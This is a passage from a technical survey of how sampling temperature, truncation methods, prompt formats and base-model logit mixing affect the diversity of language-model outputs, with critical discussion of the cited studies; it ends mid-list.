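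In practice, the number of samples limits whether very unlikely answers can be recovered. If a set of good answers has total probability $\varepsilon$, the chance that $M$ samples include any of them is at most $M\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, a thousand samples have at most a one-in-a-million chance of including one. Raising the temperature increases $\varepsilon$, but it also makes rare bad tokens more likely.

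### How heat can reduce coverage

Bad tokens usually far outnumber good ones. In the invented example below, ten of the 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are acceptable at this step. Five common acceptable tokens share 90% of the probability, five neglected ones share 9%, and the other 49,990 tokens share 1%.

| Temperature | Five common tokens | Five neglected tokens | Unacceptable tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
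| 1.0 | 90% | 9% | 1% |
| 1.2 | 80% | 12% | 9% |
| 1.5 | 44% | 9% | 47% |
| 2.0 | 8% | 3% | 89% |

Raising the temperature slightly makes the neglected tokens more likely. By temperature 2, however, they are less likely than they were before the increase, because nearly all the probability is now on unacceptable tokens.

Verine, Le Bronnec and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Diversity in Language Models*, prove a general limit of this kind. Let $V$ be the size of the vocabulary, $L$ the length of an answer, $N$ the number of acceptable answers, and $Z$ the largest gap between any two logits. At temperature $t$, the model's total probability on acceptable answers is at most

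$$\frac{N}{V^L}\, e^{ZL/t}$$

At temperature $t$, no token can be more than $e^{Z/t}$ times as likely as another, so none can have a probability above $e^{Z/t}/V$. An answer of $L$ tokens therefore has a probability of at most $(e^{Z/t}/V)^L$, and the $N$ acceptable answers together have at most $N$ times that. Coverage, which measures how much of the target distribution the model's samples represent, has the same upper bound up to a constant. As the temperature rises, $e^{Z/t}$ approaches 1 and the bound falls to $N/V^L$, the share of acceptable answers among all possible strings of $L$ tokens, which is practically zero.

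The theorem is of little use at moderate temperatures. With 100,000 tokens, 100 of them acceptable at each step, and a logit gap of 20, the limit stays above 100% until the temperature reaches about 2.9. For lower temperatures, Verine and colleagues analyse a simplified model that matches its target except at two positions. At one it neglects some acceptable tokens, and at the other it gives some probability to unacceptable ones. They show that coverage falls beyond some temperature if acceptable tokens are a small part of the vocabulary, or if the model was already close to its target. Coverage often rises before it falls, as in the table.

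They estimated how small that part is by counting the tokens that make up 90% of a strong model's probability at the least certain position in each text. These tokens were 0.03% of the vocabulary for competition programming and 3.9% for stories. But the strong model, which stood in for the target, was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an assistant. If its distribution had also collapsed, the count would leave out acceptable tokens to which it gives too little probability, so these figures may be too low.

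In their experiments, raising the temperature first increased coverage and then reduced it to zero in small models trained to write multiplication sums. On stories and competition programming, higher temperatures brought little or no gain before coverage fell. The programming result is harder to interpret because the researchers measured coverage as pass@100 minus pass@1. A model that becomes more reliable on the first attempt can score lower on this measure without losing any solutions.

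Other results are more favourable to temperature. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) tested 12 temperatures from 0.6 to 3.0 on HumanEval+, a stricter version of the HumanEval programming problems. The share of problems solved within 100 attempts rose to 91% at temperature 2.6, then fell. A temperature that high would ruin the distribution in the table above, so the useful range depends on how sharp the model's distribution is to begin with. However, the correct programs remained similar in structure. Their average structural distance was 0.175 at temperature 2.6, compared with 0.264 for a version of the model fine-tuned for variety, and no temperature closed that gap. In *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026), raising the temperature towards 2.0 also made answers more varied, but having the model think in several languages at temperature 1.0 increased variety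 about as much.

### How cut-offs work

Truncation sampling is meant to keep the benefit of a higher temperature while excluding unacceptable tokens. Top-k fixes the number of tokens kept, top-p fixes their combined probability, and min-p fixes the lowest probability allowed, as a fraction $c$ of the top token's probability.

In the six-outcome example, where the model's probabilities run from 50% to 2%, top-k with $k = 3$ keeps three tokens. Top-p with $p = 0.9$ keeps four, because the first three add up to only 87%. Min-p with $c = 0.1$ has a threshold of 5% and also keeps four. If the model instead gave one token a probability of 97%, top-k would still keep three tokens, while top-p and min-p would keep only that one. Removing the other tokens helps when they are errors. But in a collapsed model, the high probability may itself be the problem, in which case top-p and min-p remove the answers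 that a user wants back.

Temperature changes which tokens some of these cut-offs keep. When software applies temperature first, min-p keeps a token if $p_i^{1/T} \ge c\,p_{\max}^{1/T}$, which is the same as $p_i \ge c^T p_{\max}$. Setting $c = 0.1$ therefore acts like 0.01 at temperature 2 and 0.001 at temperature 3. Top-p also keeps more tokens as a higher temperature flattens the distribution. Top-k keeps the same tokens at every temperature, because temperature changes their relative probabilities but not their ranking. *Min-K Sampling* nevertheless describes all three methods as extremely sensitive to temperature.

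A cut-off never makes a new answer possible, so it can increase variety only by making a higher temperature safe to use. In Verine and colleagues' story experiment, where the temperature stayed at 1, top-p reduced coverage at every setting, from 0.086 without a cut-off to 0.058 at $p = 0.9$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.5$.

### The dispute over min-p

Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p gives better quality and more diversity than the older methods, especially at high temperatures. They supported this with human ratings, benchmark scores, comparisons by an AI judge, and evidence of wide adoption. The machine-learning conference ICLR selected their paper, the 18th highest-scoring submission, for an oral presentation in 2025.

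Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025), in *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, re-examined all four kinds of evidence and concluded that none supports the claim. In a blog post with the same title, Schaeffer says the project began with a Stanford PhD student who had tried for three months to improve on min-p. The student came to believe that all sampling methods perform about the same, and that selective reporting could make any of them look best.

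The human study compared min-p with top-p and with plain temperature sampling, but the original paper left out the scores for plain sampling, a third of the data. It reported one statistical test that pooled all conditions, including a "low diversity" condition with top-p set to 0.1, a very strict value that the original researchers later replaced. Schaeffer and colleagues instead ran 12 separate tests on the "high diversity" condition, comparing min-p with each of the other two methods on quality and diversity at temperatures 1, 2 and 3. Min-p was significantly better in five of the 12 tests. After correction for multiple tests, it was significantly better only in quality against plain sampling at temperature 3, where a cut-off should help most.

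This refutes the claim that min-p won consistently, but it does not show that the methods are equal. If they were equal, about one test in 20 should be significant by chance, or 0.6 of the 12. All 12 differences leaned towards min-p, though the tests share raters and texts and so aren't independent. The correction is also strict, which makes real but modest differences easy to miss.

Nguyen and colleagues responded with a second human study, using new raters, settings and stories. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, min-p beat the alternatives only in conditions where every method scored worse than it did elsewhere. At temperature 2, for instance, min-p produced better stories than top-p, but stories sampled at temperature 1 were better and more varied still. This result counts more heavily against using min-p to reverse collapse, because it suggests that min-p limits the harm from high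 temperatures without making them worth using.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested nine models, in pretrained and post-trained versions, on the GSM8K benchmark of school mathematics problems. They tried 31 temperatures, and six cut-off settings for each truncation method. When every method had the same number of settings, min-p performed about as well as the others. With a corrected prompt format, it scored higher than the others for two of 12 models. However, GSM8K scores measure accuracy, so this sweep did not test the variety of answers.

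The AI-judge comparison was similarly unbalanced, because min-p had received about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as plain sampling. Nguyen and colleagues also removed their original adoption figures after Schaeffer and colleagues found them unsubstantiated.

### Good tokens far down the ranking

A cut-off on a ranked list works only if the acceptable tokens are near the top. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested this. They call a model order-calibrated if every acceptable token ranks above every unacceptable one, and shape-calibrated if each token's probability is proportional to the number of acceptable answers that begin with it. Reordering the tokens destroys order calibration, and sharpening the distribution damages shape calibration even when the order is perfect.

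Researchers tested which tokens are acceptable by forcing a model to use a given token, letting it complete the text with its most probable continuation, and having an AI judge score the result. For a story starting with "In", the top-ranked next token led to a setting in 2045 and a score of 10 out of 10. "Obsidian", at rank 201, also scored 10, as did "Eco-Station" at rank 10,002, but a token at rank 208 produced the misspelling "Ineeded". Any cut-off low enough to include "Eco-Station" also admits ten thousand other tokens, many of them bad.

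The judge's strict standard makes the ranking look more disordered than most readers would find it. A token counted as acceptable only if it scored at least 9 for grammar, meaning and overall quality. The story that begins "Inedible, the clock on the wall began to tick backwards" scored 8. The judge's labels matched those of human annotators in about 81% of cases. Using ten random completions instead of the single most probable one hardly changed the results.

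A rare opening word changed the setting of the completions, but the model went back to its usual characters, a limit that the researchers do not discuss. The last human in the Eco-Station story is called Elara, the stock name from earlier, and so is the girl in a story that begins "In cartoons", from rank 42,273.

Banayeeanzade and colleagues then measured, for every possible cut-off, how many of the kept tokens were acceptable and how many acceptable continuations remained reachable. They repeated this for up to three successive tokens on prompts for stories, jokes, poems and choices of items. Even at the best cut-off, improving one measure worsened the other, and the trade-off got worse with each token. Larger models in the Qwen 3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families did slightly better overall. But when they required 80% of the kept tokens to be acceptable, the share of reachable continuations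 stayed low and did not rise steadily with model size. The study covers 14 models in total.

To see how much variety a better filter could recover, they built an oracle filter that samples only from tokens already labelled acceptable. They applied it to the first two tokens, then let the model continue normally. For each ordinary method, they searched for the temperature and cut-off settings that gave the most varied output while keeping it at least 80% valid. The table gives mean embedding distance, where higher means more varied, and Self-BLEU, which measures overlap in wording, so lower means more varied.

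| Method | Embedding distance | Self-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle filter | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| Top-k | 0.33 | 0.71 |
| Min-p | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Top-p | 0.25 | 0.86 |
| Temperature alone | 0.25 | 0.86 |

Choosing just two tokens well made a large difference, so the model could still write varied texts once something started it on a different path. Ranking explains only part of the gap between the oracle and top-k, because the oracle also drew evenly from about 1,000 acceptable tokens, which removed the concentration among them. The scores also varied widely between prompts, with standard deviations of 0.11 to 0.15.

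The researchers write that no method based on cutting off a ranked list of tokens can effectively recover diversity. This seems too strong, since in their own table top-k with a well-chosen temperature closed about half of the gap between temperature alone and the oracle. Top-k's lead over min-p is less informative, because the search included six values of $k$ but only four for min-p, two of which, 0.5 and 0.9, are so strict that they leave very few tokens.

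### A task where the right cut-off succeeds

Naming a random US state is an easier case. As described earlier, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached full validity and full diversity on this task with a cut-off based on the true number of acceptable tokens at each step. The standard methods fell short even after a search over temperatures and cut-offs, because the number of acceptable tokens changes from step to step. Dozens of words can begin the answer, but only four can complete a state's name after "New". A $k$ of 4 excludes most states at the first word, and a $k$ of 40 allows 36 wrong tokens after "New".

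For random digits, the same informed cut-off often came close to perfect across four model families when any digits were allowed, though not immediately for Llama. When the digits also had to satisfy a condition on their sum, it stayed well short of perfect, so some unacceptable digits must have ranked above acceptable ones. Cut-offs can therefore undo collapse when acceptable tokens rank above unacceptable ones and the number of tokens to keep is known, but neither condition normally holds for a story.

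### How small losses multiply

Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove two limits on what can survive over many steps. The limit for cut-offs assumes that $m$ steps are hard, meaning that any cut-off that admits few bad tokens at those steps also discards at least a fixed share of the acceptable continuations. Suppose there are ten hard steps, and each loses at least 20% of the acceptable continuations unless more than 5% of the kept tokens are bad. If 90% of complete answers must be valid, at most two steps can exceed 5%, because three would bring the valid share below $0.95^3$, or about 86%. The other eight steps each lose at least a fifth of the acceptable continuations, so at most $0.8^8$, or about 17%, of the acceptable answers remain reachable.

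The limit for temperature applies even when the ranking is perfect. It assumes that probabilities fall by a constant factor $s$ from each rank to the next, and that the acceptable tokens come first. Consider an answer with ten branching points, each with two acceptable tokens:

1. The chance of an unacceptable token at one step is $s^2$, the combined probability of everything below the top two.
2. For 90% of answers to be valid, no single step can go wrong more than 10% of the time, so $s$ can be at most $\sqrt{0.1}$, or 0.316.
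3. The two acceptable tokens then split their probability 76% to 24% at best, which has an effective number of 1.74 instead of 2.
4. Each step keeps at most 87% of the possible diversity, and ten steps keep at most $0.87^{10}$, or about 24%.

Requiring 99% validity lowers the limit to 2%. As the requirement approaches 100%, the limit approaches one answer out of 1,024 ($1/2^{10}$), or about 0.1%.

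Even 24% is too high, because the calculation allows a 10% error rate at every step. At that rate, only 35% of ten-step answers would be valid. If the total error is limited to 10% and divided equally among the steps, each can fail only about 1% of the time, and diversity drops to about 2%.

These figures assume that logits fall in a straight line down the token ranking. The researchers found that this is roughly true near the top, but that the tail is heavier, which makes high temperatures riskier. The theorem covers only temperature, so it would not apply to a cut-off that removed exactly the unacceptable tokens, as the state-naming task shows. In direct calculations with Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, sequences of two, three and four random digits showed the predicted pattern, with a worse trade-off for longer sequences.

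### A survey where temperature changed almost nothing

Temperature should work well on survey answers, because each answer is a single number, so raising the temperature for tokens is nearly the same as raising it for whole answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) had models play the part of real respondents to the World Values Survey in 12 countries. Each prompt described one person in about 60 words, covering age, sex, country, religion, trust in others and general values. The test used 10,000 respondent-question pairs covering six questions.

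Ziaei's main measure is the standard deviation of the simulated answers divided by that of the real answers, calculated for each question in each country and then averaged. A value of 1 means the simulated answers are as spread out as the real ones. The table follows Llama 3.1 70B through Tulu 3, an openly documented series of post-training stages, and then through Ziaei's own preference training (DPO) on survey answers. The models always gave their most probable answer.

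| Stage | Accuracy | Spread, all | Spread, five Western countries | Spread, seven other countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 50.3% | 1.22 | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| Preference training | 49.7% | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Reinforcement learning | 50.6% | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Preference training on the survey | 57.9% | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Supervised fine-tuning caused nearly all the loss of spread in Tulu 3's answers and barely improved accuracy. Part of that loss brought the model closer to people, because the base model's answers were more spread out than theirs. But fine-tuning reduced the spread well below the human level, especially for countries outside the West. After the survey training, the spread of the model's answers for Nigeria was 0.11. When asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, the model answered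 "never" for all 1,544 respondents, although the average answer in Kenya was 3.44 on a scale from 1 to 10.

Ziaei then raised the temperature of the survey-trained model from 0, which always selects the most probable answer, to 1. The spread rose from 0.50 to 0.51, and 3.7% of the answers changed. In Qwen 3.5 9B, a smaller model with the same kind of training, the spread rose from 0.62 to 0.65, and 7.1% of the answers changed. The distance between the simulated and real distributions barely changed in either model.

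The conclusion that temperature cannot recover the spread goes further than this test supports, as Ziaei partly acknowledges. Temperature 1 samples from the model's own probabilities without flattening them, and in the sweep the most likely answer had roughly 96% of the probability on average. Higher temperatures might still restore some of the spread. If the remaining 4% were all on one other answer, a temperature of 3 would change the split to 74% and 26%. Ziaei did not test any temperature above 1, or any cut-off, so the study can't show whether fine-tuning sharpened the distribution or reordered the answers.

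The spread is also measured across simulated people who each answer once, not across repeated answers to one prompt, so a model can score low because it ignores differences between respondents. This seems to have happened in Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya. Ziaei estimates that the spread would be about 0.31 if each person gave the average answer for their type, and all three countries fell below the equivalent figure for that country. Random sampling could widen the distribution of answers there without matching the answers to the right people.

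Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on survey answers brought variety close to the human level. This seems to conflict with Ziaei's result for the supervised version of Qwen, whose spread fell from 0.73 to 0.68 after training. The way answers were chosen may also explain this difference. Skobelev and colleagues read the probabilities of all the answers directly, while Ziaei's setup always chose the most probable one. Under that setup, even a model that had learned people's answers perfectly would look too narrow, because it would give only the most common answer. Ziaei ran the temperature test on the two preference-trained models but not on the supervised one.

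Ziaei's last attempt at a repair was to mix two models. Each simulated respondent had a 95% chance of getting an answer from the survey-trained 70B model and a 5% chance of getting one from Qwen 3.5 9B without survey training. Ziaei calls the smaller model an unaligned prior, though its developer had already post-trained it. On respondent-question pairs not used to choose the mixing rate, the spread rose from 0.51 to 0.62, and accuracy fell from 58.3% to 57.0%. Nigeria's spread rose from 0.13 to 0.36.

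Much of this gain may be noise. Qwen was right only 39% of the time, and a few outliers can raise a standard deviation a lot. If 100 simulated people all answer 1 on a ten-point scale and five switch to 10, the standard deviation rises from zero to almost 2, close to the real figure for Nigeria on the question about wife-beating. The distance to the real distribution, which is harder to improve with stray answers, fell only from 0.54 to 0.51.

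## Can a different prompt or format recover the variety?

Changing the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it can show whether an answer is missing from the model or only from its responses to one prompt. It can also work where temperature can't. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o 200 times to choose A with probability 70% and B with probability 30%. The model chose A every time. When they swapped the percentages, it switched to B, so the instruction affected its choice but didn't produce the requested split. For some of the paper's target distributions, the logits of the top two options were more than 14 apart. A gap of 14 would need a temperature of about 17 to produce a 70/30 split, and the interface allows at most 2.

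When the same model was asked to write down the distribution instead, it gave 70% and 30%. This was easy because the numbers were in the prompt, but most prompt-based repairs rely on the same idea. They have the model put the variety inside one answer, then use ordinary software to choose from it.

### Asking for several answers with probabilities

Zhang and colleagues proposed *Verbalized Sampling* as a remedy for the typicality bias described earlier. It has three steps:

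1. The prompt asks for several answers at once, such as five jokes about coffee, each with a probability. It can also ask for unusual answers only, for instance those with a probability below 0.10.
2. Software splits the reply into separate answers.
3. The user keeps all of them, or picks one at random, either evenly or in proportion to the stated probabilities.

In one variant, the model reasons before it writes the list. In another, the user asks for five more answers in the same conversation, so the model's earlier answers are in its context.

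The theoretical argument starts from a model so collapsed that it always gives the same reply to a given prompt. A request for one joke always gives the same joke. A request for four jokes always gives the same list, but picking evenly from that list gives each joke 25% of the time. If the list comes with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, picking in proportion to them can reproduce the distribution of a base model that tells the jokes at those rates. If each stated probability is off by at most some amount, the resulting distribution is off by no more than that amount.

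This proves only that a reply with the right distribution could exist, and a trained model may not write it. The proof also requires a list long enough to hold every answer the base model might give, and five jokes are far too few.

### How much variety comes back

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. For creative writing, they collected 30 answers to each prompt, five per call, at temperature 0.7. The table shows mean embedding distance multiplied by 100, with an AI judge's quality score in brackets, averaged over the models.

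| Request | Poems | Stories | Jokes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 11.4 (61.9) | 22.2 (59.3) | 30.0 (84.0) |
| List of five | 18.3 (61.2) | 29.6 (56.9) | 58.8 (82.8) |
| Five with probabilities | 21.9 (61.0) | 34.7 (56.5) | 62.5 (82.8) |
| Reasoning, then five with probabilities | 25.8 (64.7) | 38.2 (57.4) | 62.9 (83.0) |
| Five with probabilities, then five more | 23.2 (66.4) | 36.0 (59.0) | 62.8 (81.7) |

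The basic method raises diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking for one answer, but slightly lowers quality. Most of the gain comes from asking for a list, which alone accounts for 66% of the improvement on poems, 59% on stories and 89% on jokes. Human raters also compared pairs of answers on a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar). For jokes, the list again produced most of the gain, with scores of 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. For stories, a plain list raised the score only from 2.74 to 2.76, while a list with probabilities raised it to 3.06. The human ratings cover only one model per task.

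The abstract of *Verbalized Sampling* also reports that more capable models benefit more. For the basic method on poems, this rests on one family. The gain grew from 6.2 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash to 14.8 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, but shrank from 6.4 in GPT-4.1-mini to 4.6 in GPT-4.1. The version with reasoning supports the claim better, with gains of about 7 points in both smaller models and 15 to 16 in both larger ones. Weaker models also lose more quality. GPT-4.1-mini's stories dropped from 50.1 to 43.4, while those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet stayed within 0.2 points. (Claude 3.7 Sonnet was also the judge.)

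Verbalized sampling brought the diversity score of one preference-trained model, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3, up to 66.8% of its base model's score. When asked for one answer at a time, the base model scored 22.5 and the trained version 5.3. Verbalized sampling raised the trained version's score to about 15, recovering 9.7 of the 17.2 points lost in training, or 56%. The experiment measured only the amount of variety and did not check whether the recovered answers were ones the base model used to give.

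The extra variety can be useful for training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write 1,000 competition mathematics questions with each method and had another model write the solutions. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on each set. Its average accuracy on three benchmarks was 27.2% before fine-tuning. Afterward it was 26.1% with questions requested one at a time, 30.5% with questions requested in lists, and 32.7% with questions from verbalized sampling.

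The researchers compared the methods using the same total number of answers for each, which is a fair comparison for someone who wants thirty stories. Someone who wants only one story still has to pay for five and wait for them. Longer lists add variety but reduce quality. Asking for less probable answers also adds variety, up to a point. On factual questions, probability thresholds below 1% often produced empty replies.

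### A list is not a set of independent samples

When a model writes a list, it can avoid repeating itself because each item is generated with the earlier ones in context. This helps with brainstorming but makes the diversity scores hard to compare, because repetition between lists barely lowers the mean embedding distance. Suppose a model gives the same five jokes in all six lists, and any two different jokes are equally far apart. Only 75 of the 435 pairs among the 30 answers are repeats, so the model scores 83% of what it would get for thirty different jokes, even though its effective number of jokes is five.

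When Zhang and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to name one US state at a time, it answered "California" 95 times out of 100. With verbalized sampling, they collected 100 answers in five lists of 20. "California" came up only 5 times, and the answers covered 20 states instead of 2. The other 30 states never appeared. Unless a list repeated a state, all five lists must have contained the same 20 states, so the lists had collapsed even though the answers within each one varied.

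Asking for more items in the same conversation addresses this, because the earlier lists remain in the model's context. Across 40 questions of this kind, Claude covered 5% of the correct answers with single requests, 61% with the basic method and 80% with the follow-up version.

Simulated die rolls show that items in the same list depend on each other. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro simulated 600 rolls in plain lists of five. One face came up 3 times and each of the others 117 to 120 times, which is what happens if nearly every list contains the same five faces once each. Five rolls of a real die are all different only about 9% of the time. Adding probabilities to the lists made the totals much more even, with counts between about 70 and 120. The test measured only totals, though, so it does not establish that the rolls within a list were independent.

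### What the probabilities add

Stated probabilities would add information to a list of answers if they reflected how often the base model gives each one. To test this, Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet for every US state with its probability, then compared the probabilities with how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of web text. The KL divergence from the web frequencies was 0.14 for GPT-4.1 and 0.15 for Claude. A plain list of all 50 states, which amounts to equal probabilities, had a divergence of 0.44.

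So the numbers aren't arbitrary, but this is weak evidence that they reflect a hidden distribution. Neither developer has published its training data, and a base model asked for a state might not name Texas as often as web pages mention it. A model could also roughly estimate the web frequencies from the fact that people write more about large states. The researchers call this a toy task.

A harder test used conversations in which one person tries to persuade another to donate to charity. Models played the second person, and the researchers compared their donations with those of real participants by measuring the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, averaged over nine models. The gap was 0.39 with single replies and 0.29 with lists. With verbalized sampling, it was 0.25 when software picked each reply according to its stated probability, and 0.20 when software ignored the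 probabilities and gave every candidate an equal chance. These two setups also differed in who decided the number of candidates, so the probabilities may not have made the result worse, but they were clearly not needed for the improvement. The average error for each conversation fell only from 0.65 to 0.63. As with Ziaei's mixture of models, the spread of answers improved much more than the match with particular people.

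*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (April 2026), from another team, reported a less favourable comparison for verbalized sampling. It asked models for up to 100 answers to simple questions with many correct ones. A plain request for all the answers reached 92.4% coverage with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 92.8% with GPT-4o. The original verbalized sampling prompt, placed in the system prompt, reached 89.3% and 77.6%. Much of the shortfall came from that placement, since a plain request in the system prompt reached only 83.0% and 76.3%. With the placement held fixed, asking for probabilities as well raised coverage in three of four comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o with the instruction in the user's message, where coverage fell to 87.2%. These are factual lists, so the result doesn't contradict the gains on stories, but it suggests that a well-placed request for a list is the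 baseline to beat.

Jang and colleagues also found no difference between the two formats on their artificial targets. Whether GPT-4o wrote a list of examples or stated probabilities, only 3% of the probability was in the wrong place on average, compared with 43% to 52% for eight prompts that asked for one draw at a time. Their test on real opinion surveys is more informative, because the prompt did not contain the answer. On 100 questions from the Pew Research Center, they had GPT-4o answer as 100 different people, and separately asked it once for the whole population's distribution. The simulated people put 46% of the probability in the wrong place and the single description 22%. (Pew publishes its results, so the model may partly have been recalling them.)

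A description of the population doesn't help a researcher who needs individual respondents. For that case, Jang and colleagues shuffled the answer options and reworded the question on every call, which cut the error by 21%. This variety comes from outside the model. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* similarly pools answers that a model reached while thinking in different languages, and finds more variety in the pool than in the answers from any one language.

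### Letting the model make its own random number

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) still ask for one answer per call, but their prompt tells the model to write a random string first and then derive its answer from the string. Suppose the task is to give heads 30% of the time and the model writes "k7Q". The standard character codes are 107, 55 and 81, which add up to 243. If a last digit of 0 to 2 means heads and 3 to 9 means tails, the answer is tails.

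This works even when the model is bad at randomness, because adding up many characters cancels their biases. For a sum reduced to one of $M$ equally likely results, the error from uneven characters is at most

$$\frac{\sqrt{M-1}}{2}\prod_{i=1}^{n} 2d_i$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between character $i$'s remainder and an even spread. For a fair coin, $M$ is 2. If every character gives an even code 80% of the time, $d_i$ is 0.3 and each factor is 0.6. One character alone would give an 80/20 coin, while ten bring it to about 50.3/49.7. The formula assumes that the characters are independent. Misaki and Akiba prove a second bound that allows dependence, as long as no character is too predictable from the ones before it.

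They tested five models on choices with set probabilities and scored them by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. On a 30/70 coin, GPT-4o scored 0.117 without the string, the same as answering "tails" every time, and 0.010 with it. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, went from 0.070 to 0.002, matching a proper random number generator.

Jang and colleagues seem to contradict this. They also had GPT-4o work through a sampling procedure step by step, and 48% of the probability was still misplaced. They attribute the error to the random number that the procedure starts from, and GPT-4o is poor at producing random numbers. Asked for an integer from 1 to 100, it gave 42 in 78% of calls, and when told to avoid 42, it gave 37 in 52%. The results probably differ because a procedure that starts from a single number keeps all of that number's bias, while a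 long string dilutes the bias of each character. No one has yet tested the two prompts side by side.

The researchers tested open-ended requests with NoveltyBench, which counts how many of eight answers are meaningfully different. On its 100 curated questions, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 4.7 when only told to be diverse, 5.6 at a higher temperature or with paraphrased prompts, and 6.2 with the string. A combined score for variety and quality rose from 5.2 to 5.9, slightly below the 6.0 at temperature 1. On requests from real users, the string raised the count from 3.4 to 5.3.

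The model's written reasoning shows that it produced this variety most often by listing candidates and using the string to pick one, though for creative tasks it more often wrote a template and filled each slot separately. The method is therefore closely related to list prompting, with the list hidden in the reasoning and a fairer way of choosing from it. It spreads choices only over the candidates the model lists, so if those are always the same ten, even perfectly random selection won't add new ones. Small models, typically below 8 billion parameters, often get the arithmetic wrong, and some models use only the first character of the string.

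### Removing the chat template

Assistants normally receive a request inside a chat template, whose markers show where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Fine-tuning uses the same markers, so they may cue the narrow style learned during that training. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) compared the full template with the bare instruction on five small assistants and nine tasks, at temperature 1 and top-p 0.9. When they asked for a random news item 1,024 times, the templated prompt produced mostly science stories, while the bare one also produced stories about sport, health and politics.

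The bare instruction produced more varied output in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task, including all 15 for story completion. On ROCStories, a set of short everyday stories, embedding distance rose from 0.19 to 0.38 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 0.18 to 0.37 in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Replacing the markers with meaningless ones recovered little of the diversity. Even with the plain words "user" and "assistant", diversity stayed well below that of the bare instruction.

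Telling the model to be creative while keeping the template worked less well than removing the template. In a smaller Llama model, it raised the ROCStories score from 0.20 to 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the bare instruction. In the same model, telling it to be creative cut the entropy of book recommendations by more than half.

Part of the gain from dropping the template may come from the model no longer behaving as an assistant. A bare instruction looks like ordinary text to continue, and an off-topic reply counts as variety. Yun and colleagues' training experiment suggests this. They fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model twice on the same data, once with the template and once with bare instructions, so the bare format matched the second model's training.

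| Training format → prompt format | ROCStories diversity | Story Cloze diversity | WritingPrompts diversity | School mathematics | Following format instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template → template | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 39% | 31% |
| Template → bare | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.55 | 24% | 16% |
| Bare → bare | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 44% | 31% |

Yun and colleagues describe the last two rows as on par in diversity. That holds for WritingPrompts, but on the other two story sets the model trained on bare instructions kept less than a third of the gain. There, most of the extra variety came from using a format that the model had not been fine-tuned on, and the same mismatch cost it a large part of its accuracy in mathematics and its ability to follow instructions. (Programming was an exception, with the bare prompt nearly doubling the score of the template-trained model.)

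More varied samples might still help if a user can generate many and keep the best. Yun and colleagues tested this on 805 general requests, sampling up to 32 answers to each and using a reward model to pick the best. At every number of samples, the template-trained model won more comparisons with its template than without it.

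## Can the base model, or changes to internal activity, restore variety during generation?

When fine-tuning has made a good joke less likely than nonsense, the base model may still give the joke a higher probability. Running both models on the same text and combining their predictions at each token can make the joke more likely without also making the nonsense more likely.

### Averaging the two models' scores

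Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, set out to solve a different problem. Developers fix the strength of the KL penalty, $\beta$, before preference training, and trying another value normally means training again. The researchers showed that one trained model is enough to imitate the others. At the KL-penalized optimum, an answer's probability is its reference probability times $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, up to a constant. Dividing the trained model's probability by the reference model's recovers that factor, and raising it to a power $\lambda$ gives the factor for a penalty of $\beta/\lambda$:

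$$\pi_{\beta/\lambda}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_\beta(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\lambda}$$

Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives the trained model, $\lambda = 0$ the reference model, and $\lambda = 0.5$ an imitation of a penalty twice as strong. Rescaling whole answers would require a sum over every possible answer, so Liu and colleagues apply the formula to one token at a time. This amounts to a weighted average of the two models' logits, $h$:

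$$p(y_t) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\lambda\, h_{\text{tuned}} + (1-\lambda)\, h_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

In the earlier invented example of reordering, the tuned model gave the garbled text 10% and joke B 5%, while the base model gave them 5% and 25%. Averaging the two models' logits equally raises joke B to 13% and lowers the garbled text to 8%, which reverses their order in the tuned model, something no change in temperature can do.

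To test the approximation, Liu and colleagues trained a small model to summarize Reddit posts, imitated penalties from a tenth to twice the original strength, and retrained the model at each strength for comparison. An AI judge generally rated the imitations and the retrained models similarly, but Liu and colleagues didn't measure variety. Their reference model is also usually the one produced by SFT, so averaging can undo only the narrowing that came later. It would recover very little variety in Olmo 3's Think line, where SFT caused nearly all the loss.

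### Conformative decoding

Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, use the same average with the base model as the reference, and add a cut-off. At each token, their method works as follows:

1. The tuned model computes its probabilities, and top-p keeps the most probable tokens that together reach 95%.
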